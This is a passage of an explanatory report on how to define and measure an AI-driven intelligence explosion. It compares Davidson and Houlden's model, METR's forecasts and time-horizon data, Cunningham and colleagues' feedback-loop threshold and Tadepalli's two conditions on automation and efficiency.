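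Past efficiency gains are of little help in estimating the limit in the model. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a system as good as GPT-2 rose about 100-fold in three years, and Davidson and Houlden don't know of a much larger gain over any period. But that figure measures how much less compute developers need to reach a fixed level of ability. The limit in the model concerns how capable a system could become with a fixed amount of training compute, which is harder to measure and might allow much larger gains.

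### Where this test and r above 1 disagree

The initial speed-up counts towards the year's total, so a year can contain a great deal of progress even if progress slows throughout it. A year can also contain very little progress even if progress accelerates. The examples below use the research equation with a constant r and no limit on software improvement. They assume that software improved by a factor of 3 each year in the past and accounted for half of past progress. The parameter p has the same role here as λ in the simpler versions of the equation.

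| r | Initial speed-up | p | Growth of software in one year | Years of past software progress | Years of total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 1 | 105-fold | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 1 | about 850-fold | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.3 | about 850-fold | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| 1.2 | none | 1 | 3.4-fold | 1.1 | 0.55 |

In the top row, software doubles nearly seven times in the year, and the pace falls from eight times the old one to about 2.5 times by the end. This amounts to four years of software progress, which someone counting only software would probably call an explosion, but it is only two years of total progress, short of the three-year mark. With an initial speed-up of 16, which is within Davidson and Houlden's range, total progress passes three years even though r is still 0.8. It also passes three years with a speed-up of 8 if p is 0.3, because a lower p makes the slowdown more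 gradual.

The bottom row, where r is 1.2, passes the r test but falls far short of three years of progress in one year. Software grows 3.4-fold instead of 3-fold, a difference that would be hard to notice in the data. If r stayed at 1.2, progress would keep accelerating, and the year beginning just under four years after automation would contain three years of total progress. So an r above 1 does lead to an explosion under this definition if it stays there long enough, but that might take several years.

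A forecast of how fast progress will be at some moment differs from a forecast of how much progress will happen in a year. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, which has no initial jump, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. Software advances by only about three years' worth of progress at the past rate in the twelve months before that moment, because progress is slower for most of that year.

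The choice of definition therefore changes which evidence matters. A reliable measurement showing that AI had made software progress eight times faster would be strong evidence for several years of progress in one year, but almost no evidence about whether r is above 1. A bottleneck that slows everything down by the same factor reduces the years of progress gained but leaves r unchanged. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that shortages of training data would slow an explosion without stopping progress from accelerating. If that is right, data shortages are no objection under the r test, but they could still keep the gain in one year below three years of progress.

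### How much the odds depend on guesses

Some readers of Davidson and Houlden's paper object that its equations and simulations look more rigorous than the inputs justify. Several inputs are guesses, including answers from a handful of lab employees. There is no clear reason, for example, why better learning algorithms should improve on the brain by 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3,000. Simulating thousands of combinations shows what these guesses imply but doesn't make them better supported.

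The objection is right about the exact odds, and Davidson and Houlden say much the same. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", round their results to one significant figure (the unrounded odds were 57% and 18%), and write that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". But the objection doesn't show that the odds are too high, because very large explosions become more likely if the limits of software are much further away than Davidson and Houlden guess.

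The odds of gaining three years of progress in one year are probably less fragile than the odds of gaining ten. Gaining three years requires a substantial initial speed-up and an r high enough to stop progress from fading quickly. To gain ten, r must stay favourable over more than ten orders of magnitude of improvement, and whether it does depends heavily on the guessed limits.

Two variants of the model show the same difference. In one, developers use some of the software gains to shorten training runs, which must take half as long each time the pace of progress doubles. This barely changes the odds. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. The odds of gaining three years of progress in one year are then 59%, but the odds of gaining ten years nearly double to 32%. Because this variant starts from less advanced software, Davidson and Houlden had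 to choose a higher r and more distant limits, and they think those choices probably explain the increase. Despite the increase, they consider their overall conclusion unchanged.

Some of the model's simplifications make an explosion look larger than it would be. The model assumes that nobody pauses the research to understand what the AI systems have done, check that they are safe or deal with legal risks. It also assumes that each doubling of effective training compute keeps improving AI as much as it has in recent years, though developers might have to spend a lot of compute on producing good data. However, the fixed stock of chips makes total progress look smaller than it would probably be, and the model leaves out any radically new approach to AI that superhuman researchers might discover.

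### A forecast from before the 2026 measurements

METR, which evaluates AI systems' capabilities, published a small forecasting study (METR 2025) in the same month as Davidson and Houlden's paper. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records on general questions, how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold. METR defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%.

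The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of researchers, describes the result as the chance of compressing six years of progress into two. Unlike Davidson and Houlden's test, which this description resembles, METR's question counts growth in chips as well as software. A huge increase in spending on chips could therefore make the answer yes without a software-only explosion, although both groups of forecasters thought a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely. They considered faster improvement from post-training methods the most likely route.

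The 20% is also consistent with Davidson and Houlden's 60%, because METR's forecasters had to allow for the possibility that AI wouldn't automate AI research in time. For example, a one-in-three chance that full automation comes early enough, multiplied by a 60% chance that it then produces the acceleration, gives 20%.

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were closer when METR asked them to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median forecast rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Supposing that AI succeeded at day-long research tasks made little difference to either group's forecasts, since many forecasters already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but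 some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

With 18 participants, one or two different answers could have moved these medians considerably. METR calls the results only suggestive and notes that some participants may have had a different acceleration in mind from the one it defined. Cunningham and colleagues still include the forecasts among the best evidence in favour of acceleration, though both median probabilities were 20% or lower. The participants made their forecasts in 2025, before AI companies published the 2026 measurements of faster progress.

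## Defined by the strength of the feedback loop from AI capability to AI research

The forecasts in the previous section start from AI that has already automated AI research, so they can't be used to tell whether an explosion is under way while people still do much of the work. In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that applies at any stage of automation. They estimate how much a gain in AI capability speeds up the research behind the next gain. If this feedback is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even if the number of people and chips stays fixed.

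### Four terms that people run together

Much of the debate uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which has no settled meaning, as a METR research note (2026) by two of the paper's authors explains. Some writers use it for any feedback from AI capability to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses it in *When AI builds itself* to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase and define four other terms.

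| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today becomes an input to the same system tomorrow |
| Automatability of research | AI can make improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to keep capabilities progressing faster and faster, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute |
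| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time |

Nearly every technology has feedback loops, so finding one in AI research is weak evidence of dramatic acceleration. Automatability concerns what AI could do, and a company might still keep its human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption. An acceleration that levelled off after two years would be self-sustaining for those two years, but it would not be an intelligence explosion in this strict sense. Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for something closer to self-sustaining acceleration with chips held fixed.

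### The condition

The model adds two links to the research equation. Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Three numbers describe the loop:

- r, the return to research, is λ/β, as in the definition based on returns to research effort.
- u is the percentage rise in research effort when AI capability rises by 1%.
- s is the percentage rise in AI capability when software efficiency rises by 1%.

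Suppose software efficiency rises by 1%. Capability then rises by s%, and research effort by u × s%. The extra effort raises the growth rate of software by λ × u × s%, while the harder problems that remain lower it by β%. Progress accelerates if the gain is larger than the loss. Dividing both by β gives

r × u × s > 1

The product u × s is the quantity c from the discussion of applying human data to AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate it from what AI companies report.

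Full automation isn't part of the condition and matters only because it would probably raise u. Even with full automation, progress slows if r is too low. Progress can also accelerate while people still do much of the work. A doubling of software might then add only half a doubling of research effort (u = 0.5), but with an r of 2.4 the product is 1.2, which is enough for acceleration.

An acceleration that still depends on people might not last. As AI gets better at its share of the work, the tasks left to people delay more of the research, and u falls. A loop that meets the condition today may therefore no longer meet it next year.

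### Why the threshold is about 15% per point

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the statistical method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It can compare two models even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

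They set r to 1 because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set s to 6.5, the slope of ECI scores against the natural logarithm of training compute, which means that doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points to its score. They assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same amount, which might be wrong if new methods improve models only at large scale.

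If r is 1, progress accelerates when a doubling of software at least doubles research effort. A doubling of software adds 4.5 ECI points, so each point must add about 15% (1 divided by 6.5) to research effort, compounded. The test doesn't depend on the ECI's arbitrary scale. If Epoch AI had spread the same models over twice as many points, a doubling of software would add nine points, and each would need to add about half as much.

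### Why the estimate is 9%

Nobody has measured u directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. The two models are 16 ECI points apart. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear uplift at the first release and a fourfold uplift at the second, based on a survey of Anthropic's staff. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

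If research effort rises 9% per point, a doubling of software raises it by about half rather than doubling it, and r × u × s is about 0.56. Research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

This calculation combines one model's capability score with the uplift reported for another. The 16-point gap is right for the models named, since Epoch AI scores Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 141.8 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 157.7. But the staff Anthropic surveyed were rating Claude Mythos Preview, a more restricted model that the company described in April 2026. If Mythos Preview were 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a fourfold uplift would come to about 7% per point.

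As another example of the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues put Opus 4.8 one point above Opus 4.7 on Epoch AI's index. Opus 4.8 would then meet the threshold if it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did. Epoch AI's table lists a gap of 1.8 points, which would require a gain of about 30%. The two models' uncertainty ranges overlap, and scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the index, so comparing models many points apart is more reliable than comparing successive releases.

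### Why fourfold is probably too high

Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4x. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, points out that this could mean very different things. It could mean that AI is as useful to the company as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, or that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI.

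The second claim is much weaker, because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken a day. Without AI, the researcher might not have built it at all, in which case the research has not gained a day's worth of progress.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately how AI changed the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Even the value estimates may be too high. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know that result, gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven respondents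 who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. Two of them had public work that METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's survey can't directly correct Anthropic's figure, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded and most respondents didn't work at leading AI companies. But it suggests that asking about productivity without defining it carefully tends to produce a number too large for this calculation.

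Even if the fourfold figure is right about labour, overall progress would speed up by less, because research also depends on compute for experiments, which doesn't grow when people work faster. Anthropic itself estimated that the reported uplift made overall progress less than twice as fast. Redwood Research assumes that progress in AI research rises with labour speed to the power of 0.55, so making labour four times as fast would make progress about 2.15 times as fast. It guessed, with low confidence, that AI had made labour only about 1.55 times as fast.

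The next table spreads each of these figures over the same 16 points, with the other two terms set to 1 and 6.5.

| Interpretation of the evidence | Rise in research effort | Gain per ECI point | r × u × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourfold uplift, counted in full | 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 |
| Fourfold labour speed, with Redwood Research's allowance for experiments | 2.15-fold | 5% | 0.31 |
| METR respondents' estimates of value, from 1.3 times in March 2025 to 2 times in March 2026 | 1.54-fold | 2.7% | 0.18 |
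| Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 times, with the same allowance | 1.27-fold | 1.5% | 0.10 |

### Why the gap may be closing

All four figures are averages over more than a year of progress, but the condition depends on what the latest point of capability adds. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain from each point has been rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests the company now finds AI labour far more valuable.

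If the average gain is 9% per point, the loop could already have passed the threshold. Had the gain per point started near zero and risen steadily, the most recent points would add about 18% each, more than the 15% required. With an average of 5%, they would add about 10%, which is below the threshold. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends heavily on the fourfold figure being too high.

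The threshold depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate, covering all software work rather than just training efficiency, in which software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below even the 9% average. But AI labour has risen rapidly, so research effort is now growing faster than in 2024, which lowers r and raises the threshold. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

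Spending data offer another way to estimate u. A company that keeps its costs down will spend on each research input roughly in proportion to its contribution. If inference for AI researchers takes 20% of research spending, a 1% increase in AI labour should raise research effort by about 0.2%. Data on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer imply that one ECI point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI labour. For one point to add 15% to research effort, inference would then have to take between half and all of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the current share, though they think it is still low. The trade-off estimates are also out of date and come from combining two studies of different tasks.

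### Acceleration only in narrow capabilities

The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, which it could do without getting much better at running a business or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split capability, treated so far as a single number, into narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, and broad capabilities, which affect the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

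Whether software progress accelerates depends only on narrow capabilities. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, software gains must keep improving them at a sufficient rate. Suppose the narrow feedback loop is strong enough that each 1% gain in software raises software's growth rate by 0.2%. If the same gain makes further software improvements 0.3% less effective at raising broad capabilities, broad progress slows while software progress accelerates. This could happen if ordinary scaling made AI better than people at optimising algorithms, but a shortage of suitable data limited its progress on other tasks.

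In external testing reported in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, compared with two for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The testers thought an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement them. But they noted that the model judged the quality of its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. The task also had a clear score and fast feedback, unlike many problems in AI research.

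A narrow acceleration would probably spread beyond AI research. Mathematics, coding and other work that is easy to check could also advance quickly, while messier fields lagged behind. A narrow system might also discover a method that lets AI learn from far less data, which would then raise broad capabilities. The ECI isn't well suited to telling these cases apart because it measures general capability, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field.

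### Temporary spurts

An acceleration can also stop because AI speeds up only part of the work needed to build a model. Suppose training takes 100 units of compute, split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient reduces the total to 55 units. No further improvement can bring the total below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of acceleration a growth spurt, which ends unless AI starts to improve the first process too.

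Some parts of AI development also have limited room for improvement. If the low-level programs that run a model's calculations use 50% of a chip's capacity, better programs can at most double its output. Other algorithms have already improved by many orders of magnitude and may still improve much more. AI seems likely to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture.

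The 15% threshold counts only training efficiency, but more efficient inference also creates a feedback loop. It allows more AI researchers to run, and they can improve both training and inference. This second loop adds to the first. If the training loop has a strength of 0.56, the inference loop would need to supply another 0.44 to bring the total to 1.

One experiment suggests that the second loop is weak for now. In July 2026, Cunningham and other METR researchers compared how well AI agents and people could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. If agents quickly use up the easy improvements, running more of them adds little.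 But the agents' results came from a single run on one optimisation problem, so they are weak evidence of how later models would do or how agents would do in other kinds of research.

### When revenue buys more chips

In all these cases the supply of chips stays fixed. In reality, more capable AI brings in more money, and AI companies spend much of it on compute. Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition to include this:

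software loop + loop through training compute and data + loop through compute for research > 1

The software loop is r × u × s, as before. In the second loop, revenue pays for larger training runs and more data, which make the next model more capable even if the algorithms don't improve. In the third loop, revenue pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, which improve the algorithms.

For example, suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.56 and each ECI point raises a company's revenue by 5%, with spending on chips rising in proportion. Ignoring data, the second loop has a strength of 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.33. If compute accounts for 60% of research effort, the third has a strength of about 0.2. The total is 1.08, so progress accelerates, although it would slow if the company could get no new chips. The 5% and 60% are invented to illustrate how a fairly modest rise in revenue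 could bring the total above 1.

Software alone can keep accelerating progress only while the feedback loop is stronger than a certain threshold. A company whose progress is speeding up while its chip supply grows may have a software loop well below that threshold. To show that software alone is responsible, researchers would have to subtract the effect of the added compute.

Davidson and colleagues provide the general theory behind this extended condition. Their model includes a loop through the wider economy and several research sectors, such as software and hardware, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Growth becomes explosive when the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop could do so alone. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity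 within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to the remaining tasks fast enough.

That result supports an economy-wide explosion and leaves the software-only case open. Forethought also separates the loops, roughly estimating a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loop through the whole economy has shown little strength so far. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But an AI company can buy more chips with more revenue or more willing investors, even if the whole economy isn't growing, so this smaller version of the loop is already operating.

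### The data that would settle more of this

The largest unknowns in the condition are facts that AI companies either have already or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the following, among other things:

| Data from AI companies | What the data would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute for models released since 2024 | Growth of software efficiency |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Growth of human research labour |
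| Spending on experiments and on inference for research, by area and over time | Growth of research effort, and how much of it depends on AI |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth of research effort, by a second method |
| Randomised trials of the productivity gained from more capable models | Response of research effort to capability (u) |
| Results of AI systems working autonomously on real model-training problems | How much AI contributes to research without people |
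| Efficiency gains at several scales of training | Response of capability to software (s) |
| Revenue over time, and how financing costs respond to better models | Strength of the loop through spending on chips |

Anthropic's survey compared Mythos Preview with no AI, but the condition depends on the gain from one level of capability to the next. The randomised trials could measure that gain if a company gave some research teams a new model and others the previous one.

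Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, to find out how well one replaces the other. Since that would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. METR also recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity, because they may give less biased answers than people judging their own work.

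## Defined by two conditions: more research tasks automated and cheaper AI labour

All the definitions so far combine people and AI systems into a single quantity of research effort. Chan and colleagues worried that a vast number of mediocre researchers might still be unable to replace one genius, and in October 2026 Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, based a definition on that concern. The standard research equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible. The equation also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace any human researcher.

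Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks and AI progress into two kinds, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. If the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

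These meanings differ slightly from the usual ones. If a new model writes better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts the gain as efficiency, because AI could already write code. This makes quality and quantity interchangeable within a task, so a smaller version of the Radford problem remains. For instance, enough cheap attempts at choosing a research direction can replace one excellent choice. Tadepalli accepts this as more plausible for a single task than for research as a whole.

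### Why both conditions are necessary

The tasks in Tadepalli's model are complements, so extra work on one can't fully make up for a lack of work on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another, and Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61. The table below applies the model to a company with a fixed human staff, whose research output without AI is set to 1.

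| Amount of AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the human staff | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times the human staff | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times the human staff | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | about 370 | about 130,000 |

If only efficiency improves, the company moves down a column. At 50% automation, going from ten times the human staff to unlimited AI labour raises output only from 4.3 to 5.9, because people must still do the other half of the tasks. If only capability improves, the company moves along a row. In the top row, the chips supply the same amount of labour whether AI can do half the tasks or nearly all of them, so automating more tasks only spreads that labour over more of them. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth. Without them, the number of AI researchers is fixed, and a fixed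 workforce can't keep up as ideas get harder to find.

The model has a formula for each limit. If L is human labour, X is AI labour and α is the share of tasks that AI can do, then

research output ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

research output ≤ L + X

For acceleration to last, both limits have to rise fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Suppose a 1% rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. With λ and β as in the research equation, the two conditions are

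λη > β and λμ / (1 − σ) > β

The first condition is the same as Ord's when η is 1. The second is new. Like the feedback-loop condition, it doesn't require full automation. In the model, some tasks always remain for humans, but the share of these tasks can shrink fast enough that they don't hold research back.

Both conditions describe the long run. If AI labour is already plentiful but people still do many of the tasks, rapid automation can speed up progress for a while, even if efficiency improves too slowly to sustain the speedup. For example, if AI labour is 100 times the human staff, raising the share of tasks automated from 50% to 90% multiplies research output by about 12. Progress would slow again once few human tasks remained and the amount of AI labour became the limit. A company's progress could therefore accelerate even if it didn't meet both conditions.

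### The two ratios

Nobody can measure η or μ directly, because the level of AI technology has no natural unit. Tadepalli instead turns each condition into a ratio of growth rates, which has to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

capability returns = (k × s × growth of time horizon) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

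A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The growth rates are continuous and yearly, so a rate of 0.86 means research effort grows about 2.4-fold a year.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | Weighted average of four published estimates |
| Growth of research effort | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | Staff numbers at leading AI companies |
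| Growth of time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | METR's measurements since 2023 |
| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | A separate estimate of the effect of training compute |
| How quickly long tasks become rare, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Lengths of tasks in METR's tests |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Economic models of automation |

The efficiency ratio is r, the returns to research effort, applied to the cost of running AI instead of training it. Each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the factor of 2 that the condition requires. The capability condition is met by a much wider margin, because each doubling of effort cuts the human-only share of tasks by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the first limit on research output about 11-fold.

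An efficiency ratio of 1.07 is too close to 1 to be conclusive. If research effort had grown 2.5-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, the ratio would be 1. Tadepalli measures effort by staff numbers, so accounting for uplift from AI tools would lower the ratio. Counting a wider group of people would raise it, because research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year. Using that rate gives a ratio of about 4.4.

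### Why 49% is not the probability of an explosion

Tadepalli tested how much these uncertainties matter by drawing all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

Tadepalli explicitly rejects reading the first figure as a 49% chance of an explosion. The draws come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so the share depends on how wide the ranges are and how much weight each estimate gets. For example, the median capability ratio in the simulation is 2.0, well below the baseline of 3.5, because the baseline values of k and σ are towards the favourable ends of their ranges. Tadepalli also thinks the data, which are noisy and describe past AI development, could not support a precise probability even if the model were exactly right.

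The simulation is more informative about which condition is harder to meet. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. This comparison doesn't depend on whether either ratio is above 1, or on the growth of research effort, because that growth is the denominator of both ratios.

The growth rate of efficiency is also the main source of uncertainty about whether the simulation produces an explosion. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by more than a factor of ten.

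Tadepalli concludes from this that a government that wanted to slow AI progress could limit efficiency gains rather than capability gains. In the model's baseline case, a 6% cut in the efficiency ratio would rule out an explosion. But the uncertainty about the ratio is far larger than 6%. If the true ratio were 0.8, the limit would be unnecessary, and if it were 2, a 6% cut would achieve very little.

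### How time horizons stand in for automation

The share of AI research tasks that AI can do is hard to measure because nobody has published a complete list of the tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the share changes.

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). METR timed skilled professionals on software and machine-learning tasks that took between one second and 30 hours, then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fitted a curve of success rate against task length and found the length at which the curve crossed 50%. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, reaching about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3.

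In January 2026, METR released a revised set of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). On these tasks, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Tadepalli uses the faster rate because it covers the years in which developers have applied leading AI systems to research. The slower rate would lower the capability ratio from 3.5 to about 2.3.

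Tadepalli needs four assumptions to get from a time horizon to a share of tasks:

- The time a human expert needs for a task measures its difficulty for AI.
- AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no task longer than it.
- Tasks count in proportion to the hours they take, so one eight-hour task counts as much as eight one-hour tasks.
- Above four hours, task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of length removes the same fraction of the remaining work.

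With k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that was still beyond AI. If 40% of research hours were in tasks longer than the horizon, one doubling would cut that share to about 16% and a second would cut it to about 6%.

### Task length as difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the first assumption by estimating the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. The time a task takes humans predicted its difficulty well overall, and the relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

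GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, so the growth since then includes this easier stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But the tail in Tadepalli's calculation starts at four hours, and growth beyond that point could be slower than the average since 2023.

Other measurement errors would matter less, because the capability ratio depends only on how fast the horizon grows. For example, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate are four to six times shorter than at 50%, but double just as quickly. They also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code, and that AI performance fitted the contractors' times better. An AI system with an eight-hour horizon might then manage only jobs that take an experienced insider between half an hour and an hour and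 a half. The measured horizon would be far too long for insiders' work, but its growth rate would still be right if the insiders' advantage were the same for jobs of every length.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, supports this distinction. It accounted for uncertainty in the human times, including uncertainty from failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

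### The tail of long tasks

The Pareto assumption has weaker support. Tadepalli estimates k from the 96 tasks with measured human times of the relevant kind. Only 15 of these took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's set includes 31 tasks that it lists at eight hours or more, but only five of those lengths come from recorded human attempts.

If the task lengths followed a Pareto distribution, k would be about the same wherever the fit started. Instead, it rises from 0.52 for tasks above one hour to 0.73 above two hours and 1.31 above four. Tadepalli includes the lowest of these values in the simulation, and that value still gives a capability ratio of about 1.4. Combined with the slower, long-run growth of time horizons, however, it gives a ratio of about 0.9, which fails the condition.

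There is also no particular reason to expect METR's tasks to have the same mix of lengths as AI research. METR chose them as tests, and long tests are expensive because people have to be paid to complete them. Tadepalli compares them with two other sets of tasks, which give k values of 1.34 and 1.87, but one covers 44 occupations across the economy and the other comes from a study that asked software developers for jobs of no more than two hours. None of the data used to fit the tail includes anything like a research project that takes a team several months.

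AI systems have now reached task lengths for which there is little data. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model completed most of the tasks, leaving few long ones that could distinguish it from a better model. METR stopped adding models to the original chart in May 2026.

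### METR's November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

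Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results count against the assumption that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. Judging an argument or choosing what to study next may take an expert an hour, while AI can already complete some coding jobs that would take an expert a day. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results for training. METR's earlier tasks were all scored automatically, so the time horizons measured on them may have grown faster than the share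 of AI research that AI can do.

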